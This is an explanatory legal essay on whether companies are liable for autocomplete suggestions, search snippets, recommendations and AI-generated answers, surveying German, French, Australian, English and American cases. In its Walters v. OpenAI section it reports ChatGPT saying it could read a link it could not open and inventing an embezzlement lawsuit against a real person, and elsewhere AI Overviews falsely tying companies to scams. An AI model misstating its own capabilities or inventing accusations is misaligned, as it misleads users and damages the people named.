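# Who answers for a machine's words? Court decisions on search suggestions, snippets, recommendations and AI answers

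## The kinds of output and the order of the questions

Search engines, video sites and chatbots show users words about people and companies, and some of those words are false and damaging. Since about 2010, courts in Germany, Japan, Australia, the United States and elsewhere have had to decide whether the company that runs the system is legally responsible for them. Early cases dealt with suggestions, the search phrases that an engine proposes while the user types (usually called autocomplete), and with snippets, the short extracts from web pages that appear under their links in search results. Other cases concern recommendations, the items made by others that a system selects to show a user. The newest cases concern generated text, which an AI model writes in a chatbot or in an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its ordinary search results.

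Judges have mostly decided these cases under laws older than the technology. They apply defamation law or its national counterpart and, in the United States, also Section 230, a 1996 statute under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is unsettled whether Section 230 covers sentences that the service's own system generated. There are still few rulings on generated text, so lawyers on both sides rely on the older rulings. How well those apply depends largely on what each system does with other people's words.

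### How the four kinds of output arise

A suggestion starts from other people's searches. On its help page Google explains that the engine looks for common queries that match what the user has typed so far, then takes account of language, location, rising interest in a topic and the user's own past searches. If someone types "best star trek", the engine finds the usual endings, "series" and "episodes", to use an example that Google gives in a longer blog post. This makes a suggestion sound like a plain record of what users type, which isn't quite right. For a long query that few people have typed, the engine may predict only the last part, from phrases that are common elsewhere, so the finished line could be one that nobody ever searched for. The engine also draws on word patterns from across the web. And since 2016 Google has had a policy of keeping offensive or hurtful predictions away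 from the names of individuals, which means that the company now filters as well as counts. (The German Federal Court of Justice gave its ruling on autocomplete in 2013, before that policy existed.)

A snippet is made up of words the page's owner wrote. Google explains in *Control your snippets in search results*, its guide for website owners, that the engine takes the extract automatically from the page, or sometimes from a description the owner has put in the page's code. It picks the passage that best fits the search, so two people may see different snippets of the same page. Owners can block snippets or cap their length. The engine only selects and cuts the words, but a cut can do harm if it removes the wrong one.

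A recommendation system doesn't change the words it recommends. It scores items that other people have uploaded by how likely a particular user is to watch or click on them, and shows the highest-scoring items first. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), contrasts this curating of third-party material with AI systems that generate original content, but notes that American courts already disagree about highly personalised feeds.

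Generated text comes from a language model, which developers train on a very large body of text until it can estimate which word (strictly, which fragment of a word) is likely to follow any run of words. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete, without looking the answer up at any point in this process. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) contrasts voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which retrieve fixed answers, with generative tools, which produce original text that no human wrote.

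Many products now add a search step, in which the system finds web pages that seem relevant and puts them into the model's input before the model writes an answer. An AI Overview combines a written summary with links to such pages, and a reader can click a symbol beside a passage to see its listed sources, which may or may not support it. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich I Regional Court, a publishing house and a related company complained that AI Overviews had associated them with subscription traps and unrelated firms. The judges found that none of the linked pages made this connection. The source listed first, a law firm's warning to consumers, did not mention either company.

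Dora Quill, an invented example, is an accountant who lectures on how to detect fraud. If enough people search for "Dora Quill fraud" to find her lectures, the engine will suggest the phrase to anyone who starts typing her name. The words come from users, but they now reach people who had never thought of connecting her with fraud. If a newspaper writes that Dora Quill, a well-known accountant, will speak about fraud in Leeds, a snippet might shorten this to "Dora Quill ... fraud". Every word is still the newspaper's, and the engine has only removed the ones in between. If a man with a grudge uploads a video titled "Dora Quill fraud" and a recommendation system shows it to a hundred thousand people, the system has supplied the audience without changing the video or its title. Then someone asks a chatbot about her, and it answers, "Yes, Dora Quill was convicted of fraud in 2019." The chatbot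 has added the "yes", the conviction and the year. If it searches the web first, it may give the same answer with a link to the notice of her lecture.

Real products combine these outputs. In the Munich case, a user who entered the company's name got the German word for "scam" as a suggestion, and the AI Overview for the combined search began with "Ja" (yes). Ordinary links and snippets were available alongside it. A court may therefore have to consider several kinds of output from a single search, and much can depend on which of them the claimant challenges.

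### What a claimant has to establish

Defamation in the United States is state law, and the Digital Media Law Project warns that its elements often vary from state to state. The usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that judges often cite. EFF's *Defamation*, part of a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the Restatement's four elements, which amount to this:

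1. a false and defamatory statement about another person;
2. publication to a third party, without a privilege that excuses it;
3. fault on the publisher's side, at least negligence;
4. special harm (roughly, a provable financial loss), unless the statement is of a kind for which the law does not require it.

Publication here means conveying the statement, in print or otherwise, to at least one person other than its subject. A chatbot's answer to a single user can be enough if that user is not the subject.

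The differences between the lists became an issue when Robby Starbuck, a Tennessee filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 false statements that he attributes to its AI tools. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, set out both states' versions. Delaware's has five elements: the statement is defamatory, it reached a third party, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party would understand it as defamatory, and it caused injury. Tennessee's requires publication and a state of mind ranging from knowledge of falsity to negligence. Delaware also presumes damage for certain kinds of accusation. Tennessee does not, but it accepts emotional distress as damage. In both states, the Constitution also requires public figures to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

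All of this assumes a human speaker whose state of mind a court can examine. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government, says several elements of defamation are hard to apply to AI. An algorithm cannot form an intent, so they expect courts to look for fault in how the company designed and deployed the model, or in its failure to correct an output after notice, meaning a complaint that identified the error. They also expect claimants to have trouble showing how a model produced a sentence, because companies disclose little about training data and past prompts.

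German courts handle such disputes through a claim for violation of personality rights. The claim rests on section 823 of the Civil Code, which protects a person's rights against unlawful injury, and section 1004, which originally gave property owners a claim to stop an interference. Judges read both in the light of the constitution, and they extend a version of the right to companies whose standing as a business is at stake. To decide whether the AI Overviews violated that right, the judges in LG München I first worked out what each statement would mean to an unprejudiced and sensible audience, regardless of what the author intended. They then classified each statement as fact, which evidence can prove or disprove, or as opinion. Finally, they weighed the claimant's right against freedom of expression. People must generally put up with true statements of fact, even hurtful ones, but not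 with untrue ones. Opinions have wider protection, but less of it when they rest on untrue facts.

The biggest difference from the American claim is fault. A German claimant seeking an injunction need not prove fault, though damages under section 823 require intent or negligence. The court instead decides whether the defendant is a direct infringer, who caused the violation, or an indirect infringer, who contributed to someone else's violation and is usually liable only after notice. The problem of a machine without a state of mind therefore hardly arises in German injunction cases, which depend mainly on whose statement it was.

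### The order of the questions

Put together, the two bodies of law give five questions, and it makes sense to take them in this order:

1. Does the output state a fact about the claimant? Three words in a search box may state nothing. Google maintains that its predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", though it concedes that people might take them that way.
2. Who published it, or whose content is it? Common-law judges ask about publication, and German judges ask whether the words are the company's own content or a third party's.
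3. Does a statute shield the service? In the United States this means Section 230. In the European Union it is mainly the hosting safe harbour, which protects a service that stores users' content until it knows that the content is illegal.
4. Was there fault?
5. What can the court order?

The order is logical, but courts do not always follow it. The Munich judges decided whose content the AI Overview was before they considered what it meant. Once they had decided it was Google's own, the hosting safe harbour was almost automatically unavailable, so they answered the second and third questions nearly together. American defendants often have reason to raise Section 230 early, because it can end a case before the court examines truth or fault. But in *Starbuck* Google argued only publication, actual malice and damages, and accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory.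 Quinn Emanuel observed that many of the first suits over conversational AI rely on theories that do not involve Section 230. A court's failure to mention the statute in such a case is not evidence that the statute does not apply.

### How much each kind of ruling is worth

A judgment from a country's highest court carries the most weight, but it covers only the output that court considered. The German Federal Court of Justice ruled on autocomplete in 2013 and on search engines in 2018. The Munich judges, who wanted a different result for AI Overviews, took ten numbered paragraphs to explain why neither decision settled the matter. The same limit applies to *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the US Supreme Court dealt in 2024 with how platforms display and rank posts. Bloomberg Government presents it as protecting the "arranging and presenting" of other people's speech, and a sentence that no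 other person wrote arguably falls outside that description.

A federal appeals court's rulings bind the federal trial courts in its own group of states, but federal courts elsewhere don't have to follow them. American law on recommendations can therefore conflict from one region to another. Among the decisions Quinn Emanuel reviewed, one appeals court let claims over TikTok's algorithm go ahead in 2024, and another applied Section 230 in Meta's favour in 2025.

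*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that the Munich decision is an interim injunction. Courts grant these when a matter cannot wait for a full trial, and the claimant only has to make the facts credible. Here an affidavit was enough to establish that the publishers had no ties to the other firms, because Google offered nothing specific against it. The legal reasoning is much more thorough than the fact-finding and deserves to be taken seriously, but the decision comes from a regional court, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google would challenge it. Under section 542 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, interim proceedings end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could reach the question only through an ordinary lawsuit.

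A refusal to dismiss decides less than headlines tend to suggest. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case early, and the judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true. In Delaware the claim need only be possible, not probable. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had generated an admission that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly claim the system habitually produced falsehoods and then rely on this output. Adams let the allegation stand because it was at least possible that the output was accurate, and denied the motion "without casting any position on the viability of Starbuck's claims". Federal courts require somewhat more, since a claim there must be plausible. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of James Keene's suit over AI Overviews to proceed, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene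 Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) he filed a new version of the complaint on 14 October. No court has yet tested its allegations against evidence. A decision that grants a motion to dismiss can be more informative to a lawyer, because the judge may have held that the claim fails in law even if every alleged fact is true, as in many of the Section 230 cases.

Summary judgment comes later, when the parties have exchanged evidence and the judge finds no real dispute of fact left for a trial. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court gave summary judgment to OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about false statements from ChatGPT. The court could rely on expert testimony that the claimant had not rebutted, so its findings have more evidence behind them than anything in *Starbuck* so far. The decision is still weak precedent. Google cited it in Delaware, but Adams did not follow it, partly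 because there was no comparable record yet and partly because Delaware does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement.

Bloomberg Government reported that by December 2025 most American suits over chatbots' falsehoods had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before any substantive ruling. A settlement doesn't resolve any legal question, and its terms are often secret. The scarcity of rulings is probably a large part of why one trial judge's decision in Georgia and one interim order from Munich get so much attention.

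## Does the output state a fact about the claimant?

Google's defence in the autocomplete cases starts with the missing verb in suggestions such as "Dora Quill fraud". That could refer to a fraud she committed, one she suffered or one she lectures about. On this view, a user who sees the phrase learns only that other people have searched for it. If that is right, a defamation claim fails at the first question, because the claimant has no statement to prove false.

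The defence argues both that the words mean nothing until somebody runs the search and that they mean many people have typed them, which is true. These arguments don't fit together very well. The second is weak where the engine has put the phrase together itself. Even where many people have typed the phrase, a reader may infer that if so many people look up a company together with the word "crook", there is probably something to find. Whether that inference counts as part of the meaning depends on how much the judges expect a reader to know about search engines, and on whether they consider the reader at all.

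### Three rulings on suggestions

In March 2011 a court in Milan ordered Google to remove search suggestions that paired a businessman's name with the Italian words for "fraud" and "con man". The judges thought that a user who merely saw the pairing would immediately doubt the man's honesty and suspect him of something unlawful.

In France, anyone who typed "Lyonnaise de g" into Google in late 2010 saw "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" ("escroc" means crook) as the third suggestion. The company, Lyonnaise de Garantie, complained on 28 October, and on 7 December a bailiff recorded that the phrase was still appearing. The company sued for public insult rather than defamation. Under French press law, defamation alleges a specific fact and an insult is abuse that alleges none, so Google could not win merely by showing that "escroc" stated no fact.

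Google argued that the average user sees a suggestion as a way of querying the engine, that the layout rules out any confusion, and that users judge the phrase by the results it leads to. The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Eric S., Google c./ Lyonnaise de garantie* (2011), disagreed. The suggestions appeared before the user had finished typing the name, so the insult reached people who had not asked for it, and there was no warning to soften it. The judges accepted that the linked pages were relevant, but the pages did not help Google because they concerned a dispute with a different company, Omnium, and anonymous complaints about a "Lyonnaise de Gestion". The court upheld the order to remove the phrase and an award of one euro (the company had asked for €50,000).

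The Cour de cassation (2013), France's highest civil court, quashed that judgment on 19 June 2013. It reasoned that a purely automatic process with random results had produced the pairing, so the operator could not have intended to make the remark or to give the words a meaning beyond their juxtaposition and their use as a search aid. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Versailles.

The judges considered what the operator intended, without considering how a reader would understand the words. That approach is easier to understand in a claim for insult, where French law presumes an intention to harm and allows the defendant to rebut it, but it is a less natural way to decide what words mean. "Random" is also an odd description of a system that chooses phrases largely because people search for them often. The German Federal Court of Justice had reached the opposite view of a suggestion's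 meaning a month earlier.

The Australian case concerned images as well as search suggestions. Milorad Trkulja complained that searches such as "melbourne underworld crime" returned his picture among those of convicted Melbourne criminals. When someone entered his name, the suggestions included "criminal", "underworld" and "is a former hit man", as Lawyers Weekly reported in *Defamation lawyers to watch landmark Google suit with interest*. An appeal court in Victoria dismissed the claim because it thought none of this could defame him. The High Court of Australia unanimously reversed that decision in *Milorad Trkulja (aka Michael Trkulja) v Google LLC* (2018).

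The test in Australian defamation law is what an ordinary reasonable person would take from the material. This person reads casually and is quicker than a lawyer to draw unflattering conclusions. Google argued for a better-informed reader, relying on what reasonable internet users supposedly know about search engines. The judges considered this argument mistaken, according to Mondaq's *Defamation Update Google Under Fire Again*. They found that at least some of the results could convey that Trkulja was "somehow opprobriously associated with the Melbourne criminal underworld", as quoted in AILA's case note *High Court reinstates Google case*.

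It is less clear how much this decides about a bare suggestion. The finding covers "at least some" of the results, including the photographs, and does not single out the suggestions. One of the suggestions, "is a former hit man", also had a verb, so it forms a complete sentence when it follows a name. And the High Court decided only that the claim was arguable. As LSJ's *Googling defamation law* points out, it did not hold that search results are necessarily capable of defaming anyone, or that Google necessarily publishes them. According to a case note from the University of Melbourne, the judges thought that a search engine's liability might depend less on meaning than on innocent dissemination, a defence for those who unknowingly pass on defamatory material.

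The Milan and Australian judges asked how a reader would understand the output, and they thought a few words could be enough to accuse someone. Their approach is better for defamation, because a person's reputation suffers when readers think less of them, whatever the operator intended.

The French reasoning is even harder to apply to generated text. The first half of the Cour de cassation's sentence fits a language model reasonably well, because the model also works automatically and chance often plays some part in its choice of words. The second half does not fit, because "Dora Quill was convicted of fraud in 2019" is more than a juxtaposition of search terms and has a meaning whether or not anyone intended one. Companies that offer chatbots have therefore needed a different argument, that readers know not to rely on the answers.

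### Walters v. OpenAI

The fullest judgment on that argument comes from Georgia. Mark Walters, who hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows on gun rights, sued OpenAI over an accusation that ChatGPT had generated for one reader. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes how OpenAI at first suggested that its outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". That defense would protect every chatbot answer. In January 2024, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County let the case continue in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, but it gave no reasons, so the judge's view of the argument is unknown. Once both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI could rely on what this particular reader had seen and known.

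Frederick Riehl edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF) and had been a friend of Walters for more than ten years. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl had the press release and a copy of the complaint, and wanted a summary. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) goes through the chat logs prompt by prompt.

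Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation, pasted in only the complaint's web address and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and ChatGPT first replied that it could not retrieve documents. When he entered the address again, it apologised and summarised a lawsuit that did not exist, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF. Riehl asked again whether it could read the document. ChatGPT replied that it could, and this time named the defendant as Mark Walters. When Riehl asked for the passage about Walters, ChatGPT made one up. Walters had never held either post, and the real complaint had nothing to do with him.

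Riehl looked for reports of the accusation and found none. The case number in the answer belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. He called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who said the story was made up. When Riehl entered this into ChatGPT, it generated a reply that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters. Riehl took about an hour and a half to establish that the accusation was false, the ABA Journal reported, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts again and could not reproduce the error.

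Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. A line directly under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and another notice appeared when users signed up or logged in. The terms of use, which he accepted in January 2023 and again on the day of the exchange, included the same warning and an instruction to check the output, with human review if necessary. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional" answers.

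The memorandum is one party's account, but the judge relied on much the same facts. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes a passage of the order that mentions both the unreadable link and the model's lack of information about the period when SAF filed its complaint. Press reports are less consistent. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) says ChatGPT named Walters as a plaintiff, but the invented lawsuit was against him. It also says the claim failed for lack of publication, a ground that does not appear in the fuller accounts of the judgment.

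Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. She gave three grounds, and each was enough to end the case.

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason first held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have understood the output that way, given the warnings, the cutoff date and his earlier experience. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her as writing that such a user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". She added that Riehl himself did not believe it.

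The second ground was fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Cason replied that "such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", since no amount of care could then protect a developer. She also held that Walters was a public figure, partly because he claimed an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment of his show, and so had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce false output and led the industry in doing so, and Walters did not rebut this testimony.

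The third was damages. Walters admitted at his deposition that he had suffered no harm, and he had told friends that the case was bringing him huge media attention. He could not get punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia's statute requires. Presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, would have required actual malice, because the output involved a matter of public concern.

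### How far a warning can change the meaning

The last two grounds depend heavily on how Walters ran his case. The ruling on meaning could matter far more, because almost every chatbot carries a warning. The law firm Benesch reads the judgment broadly, as holding that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would take the output as fact. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough, suits of this kind are "moot". He also thinks the case was too weak to teach much.

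A narrower reading fits the order better, because Cason wrote about a reader in Riehl's unusual position. Riehl had the real complaint in front of him and knew the man the answer accused. The system had also responded that it could not open the link, then produced a summary as if it had. A stranger who asked a chatbot about Walters would have had only the general warning that some answers would be wrong. That warning also applied to the accurate summary Riehl had received earlier the same day, so it did not identify which answers were wrong.

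Walters made a similar point in his brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, when he compared OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison works because a person can doubt a statement without thinking that it states nothing. Riehl searched for news of the embezzlement and telephoned Gottlieb, which makes sense only if the answer had stated something that could be true. Riehl also testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user would have read the output that way.

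In one case OpenAI cited, the publication was full of phrases such as "could" and "we believe", and the court held that this hedging removed any defamatory meaning. That hedging qualified the accusation itself, whereas ChatGPT's sentences about Walters contained none and the caution was at the bottom of the screen. Another case is closer to OpenAI's, because the court there gave effect to a general disclaimer about the accuracy of everything in the publication. American law therefore gives OpenAI some support, though less than if ChatGPT had hedged the sentences themselves.

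AEI says that the outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' defects, which is a policy argument for giving warnings weight. But a standard line of text takes almost no effort to add, and if it defeated every claim, a company would have little legal reason to do more. A legal clinic at New York University filed a brief supporting neither side. The brief criticised the parties' "all-or-nothing" positions and asked the judge to look at the purpose of defamation law and the facts of the case, as Law360 reported in *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*.

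The reasoning is harder to apply to an AI Overview. Someone who types a company's name into a search engine has not chosen to consult a chatbot, may never have read any terms about generated text, and seldom has the original document. The Paris appeal judges' point about sudden, unrequested display fits this reader well. The Cour de cassation quashed their judgment but did not discuss that point. A notice near the summary might still matter, and so might the links, but neither gives the reader nearly as much knowledge as Riehl had, and the Munich judges did not accept that users' ability to check the links excused Google.

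Better models weaken the argument too. If a system summarises thousands of documents correctly for each one it gets wrong, a notice that it can make mistakes is still accurate but no longer a good reason to think that a particular answer isn't meant as information. Readers still take newspaper articles as statements of fact, even though newspapers often print corrections. Some of the signs that should have alerted Riehl are also less common now, since many products search the web and wouldn't respond that they cannot open a link.

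OpenAI argued that it had taken care because it had succeeded in reducing false output, and that the output had no defamatory meaning because users knew better than to trust it. Both could be true of GPT-3.5 in 2023, but as developers gather stronger evidence that they have reduced false output, it will become less plausible that users know better than to trust it.

### Similar facts in England

An English court would probably also have rejected Walters's claim, but it could have done so without deciding how the warnings affected the meaning. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Nataly Tedone of the law firm Vardags, writing on the media-law blog Inforrm, thinks a claimant would struggle to meet this test if the only reader did not believe the accusation.

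That would be a narrower basis for the result. English judges decide what words mean by asking how a hypothetical ordinary reader would understand them, so Riehl's disbelief would matter mainly to the question of harm. Suppose a radio network that was about to hire Walters had received the same answer, believed it and withdrawn the offer. One reader might then be enough for serious harm, and the judge would have to decide whether a disclaimer under the text box stopped the answer from being an accusation. Tedone doubts that the Georgia court's view of the reasonable user will last as people come to rely on AI at work and stop checking what it tells them.

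Claimants may also be unable to prove how many other people, if any, have seen a false statement about them, because answers vary with the prompt and from one user to the next. Tedone regards the question of who, if anyone, publishes an AI-generated sentence as one of the hardest still open in English law.

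## Who published it? Common-law courts on suggestions, snippets and links

The question is older for search engines, and common-law judges have given conflicting answers to it. They start from the rule that anyone who voluntarily takes part, to any extent, in conveying defamatory words to a third party is a publisher. That person need not have written the words or known that they were defamatory. The rule is this wide because the harm happens when somebody reads or hears the words. In 1894 the English Court of Appeal treated a man as a publisher because he had sat on a stool and kept pointing at a placard. In the High Court of Australia's *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), five of the seven judges started from the same rule but split three to two over how to apply it.

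A writer who locks a libel in a drawer hasn't published it if a thief passes it round, because the writer did nothing to communicate it. But newsagents and libraries do count as publishers, even though they can't read everything they handle. Judges therefore developed a defence called innocent dissemination. It protects a distributor who can prove that it did not know the material contained a libel, had no reason to think so, and was not negligent in failing to find out. A lending library lost a libel case in 1900 over a book that described a Mr Vizetelly as "not yet sober". The library employed nobody to check its books because it was cheaper to risk being sued.

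It matters whether a search engine escapes liability because it is not a publisher or because it has this defence. The claimant has to prove publication, so if an automatic process can't publish, the claim fails, and it may make no difference that the company knew about the libel. If an automatic process can publish, the company is liable unless it proves it didn't know about the libel, which is difficult once somebody has complained.

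The older cases on machines don't settle whether a search engine publishes the words it displays. A telegraph company published the telegrams it carried, because its operator wrote out the message at the far end. A telephone company did not publish calls, because the callers spoke to each other directly. A search engine has no operator, like the telephone, but it selects what people see, which a telephone doesn't do.

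### England: no human input

Metropolitan International Schools sold distance-learning courses, including one in game design called Train2Game. In March 2009 a user started a thread titled "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger" on a web forum run by the American company Designtechnica (Scheidegger was an old trading name of the school). According to the school, Google searches for "Train2Game" then showed those words in the third and fourth results. The school sued Designtechnica over the thread and Google over the snippet.

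In *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation*, Eady (2009) held that Google did not publish its search results, a question no English court had decided before. In his view, a publisher must have some knowing involvement in the process of publication, or at least have assumed general responsibility for it, as an editor does. He considered Google only a "facilitator" because no employee takes part in a search, the user chooses the search terms, and Google could not have stopped the snippet from appearing without acting in advance.

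Eady tested this against a library catalogue. A cataloguer would not be held responsible for what is in the books, but could be liable for quoting a book's allegation that a politician was corrupt, because repeating a libel is itself a libel. A snippet does something very similar, but Eady distinguished it because a cataloguer consciously chooses the quotation, whereas web-crawling "robots" had done everything here. His decision therefore depends much more on the lack of a human choice than on the words having come from someone else.

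The school had also complained to Google, and in an earlier English case a company that stored users' posts had become liable by leaving one up after a complaint. Eady thought a search engine was different because it had no single copy to take down and no control over future searches. Google had blocked the pages the school identified on its British site, though more slowly than the school wanted. It could not block the accusation itself without hiding a lot of lawful material. When its lawyers searched for "train", "game" and "scam" together, only one of the first ten results was about the school. Eady concluded that Google did not become a publisher while it was trying to deal with the complaint.

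This is the view of a single first-instance judge, who did not have to consider a search engine that refused to do anything. He ruled before trial, on whether the school could sue Google's American parent company in an English court, so the evidence was untested and there was no award.

It also creates a gap in liability. SCL's *Internet Libel* describes a later claim against the BBC, in which the claimant argued that if Google was not liable for a snippet of a BBC article, the BBC had to be. The judge refused to hold the publisher of a web page responsible for an accusation that appears only because the snippet has cut words out of their context. Together, the two rulings mean that the snippet "Dora Quill ... fraud", cut from a newspaper notice about a lecture on fraud, has no publisher in England, at least until somebody complains and Google does nothing.

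### Victoria and Hong Kong: the system did what its designers intended

Three years later a jury in Victoria found that Google had published its search results. The claimant was Milorad Trkulja, whose second case the High Court of Australia decided in 2018. According to Castelan (2012), in *Case Law, Australia*, the first case concerned image results that showed Trkulja alongside gangland figures, and ordinary results for his name with a linked article. Somebody had shot him in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004, but he had never been involved in crime. The jury decided that both sets of material meant he was so involved in crime that his rivals had hired a hit man.

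Google asked Justice Beach to set the verdict aside, relying on *Metropolitan* and other English cases, but he refused. The system was automatic, but people at Google had written its programs, and the programs worked as those people intended. The jury could therefore find that, even before anyone complained, Google intended to publish whatever the system produced. BrightLaw's *Google Inc liable for defamation* quotes him comparing Google to a newsagent, who may not want to publish a particular libel but does intend to sell the newspaper.

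Beach also held that a jury could infer consent if a company with the power to stop publication left the material up for a reasonable time after notice. Castelan presents the result mainly as making Google a publisher once it knows of a complaint, which is narrower than what Beach said. In this case notice affected the outcome through the defence of innocent dissemination. Trkulja's lawyers had written to Google in September 2009 and sent a page of the photographs. On 10 October Google emailed that it would take no action and that they should contact the webmaster. The jury accepted the defence for the images up to that day and rejected it afterwards. Google's own witness conceded that a click on one of the images would have identified the website. For the ordinary results the jury accepted the defence throughout. Beach awarded A$200,000.

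In Hong Kong, Google's search suggestions for Albert Yeung, the chairman of the Emperor Group, included "Albert Yeung triad" and the name of a triad, Sun Yee On, according to OCCRP's *Hong Kong* (2014). Google argued that it was not responsible for the suggestions and that the court had no jurisdiction over it. Its lawyer told the judge that the entire basis of the internet could be at stake, according to the South China Morning Post's *Albert Yeung's court victory over Google shows need for law to adapt*. In August 2014 Deputy High Court Judge Marlene Ng ruled against Google on both points. She found "a good arguable case that Google Inc is the publisher of the Words", the Lincoln Daily News reported.

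That ruling was preliminary, so it carried no award and did not finally decide that Google was a publisher. But suggestions are harder to fit into the English reasoning than snippets are. Eady placed great weight on Google having no part in formulating the search terms, and Google does have a part when it suggests them. Yeung complained that Google had proposed the word "triad" to people who had typed only his name.

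### South Australia: suggestions, snippets and links together

Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, sued Google over its search suggestions, snippets and links. Users of the complaints site Ripoff Report had written about her dealings with online psychics. Skinner (2015), in *Case Law, Australia*, sets out her case on publication in three parts: the search results for her name, with titles and snippets from 16 web pages; the linked pages; and the suggestion "janice duffy psychic stalker".

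Google lost at trial in 2015, and the Full Court of South Australia dismissed its appeal in 2017. Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, Australia*, reports that the appeal judges were unanimous on publication, although Chief Justice Chris Kourakis dissented on a separate defence. The A$100,000 award stood, and Duffy failed to get it increased. As in Victoria, Google became liable only after it was notified. According to *Automation no autocomplete defence online defamation*, a note on the ruling by the law firm DWW, the trial judge explained that once staff had been told about the material, its continued appearance resulted from human action or inaction and no longer simply from a machine.

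This is quite a clever way to answer Eady, accepting that human involvement matters and then finding some, but it only works after a complaint. The Full Court went further on snippets. CYRILLA's *Google Inc. v. Duffy* summarises the reasoning as being that Google had not written the material but had designed the program that "authored" the words of the snippet. "Authored" describes generated text much better than it describes most snippets, which are passages cut from somebody's web page.

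The judges needed a different argument for the links, because the accusations on the linked pages were not Google's words in any sense. Kourakis thought a snippet with enough information about a page could incorporate the page into the search result. He compared such a snippet to a note stuck on a book, telling the reader which page has the interesting gossip. Another judge, Justice Hinton, thought the snippet enticed people to click and the link then took them straight to the libel. On either view, the search engine directs people to the libel, like the man pointing at the placard.

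### Why a bare link was not publication

George Defteros, a Melbourne criminal lawyer, had acted for people who became well known in the city's gangland wars. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and incitement to murder in 2004 and withdrew the charges in 2005. In 2016 a Google search for his name still returned a link to a newspaper article published the day after he was charged, "Underworld loses valued friend at court". The trial judge found that the article portrayed him as a friend and confidant of criminals. Defteros sued Google over the linked article. He did not claim that the title and snippet in the search results defamed him, and they did not convey that portrayal.

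A solicitor at his firm had asked Google in February 2016 to remove the link, wrongly stating that a court had found the article defamatory. Google declined because it treated the newspaper, *The Age*, as a reputable source. About 150 people followed the link over the rest of the year. The trial judge held that Google had published the article to them, and that the defence of innocent dissemination stopped protecting it a week after the request. She compared the search engine to a librarian who fetches a book and delivers it with a bookmark at the right page. Google had another defence for readers with a legitimate interest, such as people looking for a lawyer, but not for the 50 or so who had clicked out of curiosity. She awarded him A$40,000.

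The High Court set that award aside by five votes to two. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson relied on a Canadian decision, *Crookes v Newton* (2011), which treats a link as a reference that tells the reader something exists and where to find it, without conveying what it says. Google had not written, encouraged or hosted the article. The two judges compared Google to a person who gives directions to a shop that sells a magazine. They also rejected the argument that notice of a complaint could make Google a publisher. In their view, a complaint is relevant to the defence of innocent dissemination but does not affect whether anyone has published anything. Their reasoning leaves little support for Beach's idea that a search engine's silence after a complaint can amount to consent.

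Justice Gageler agreed with them but did not rule out that a link could be publication. He thought a result that entices the reader to click on a particular page might be enough, and he explained *Duffy* that way, as a case where the snippets themselves were damaging. Justices Edelman and Steward reached the same outcome by taking a narrower view of publication. They thought that someone who assists a publisher is liable only if the two share an intention to publish, and that Google had no more common purpose with *The Age* than with any other site in its results.

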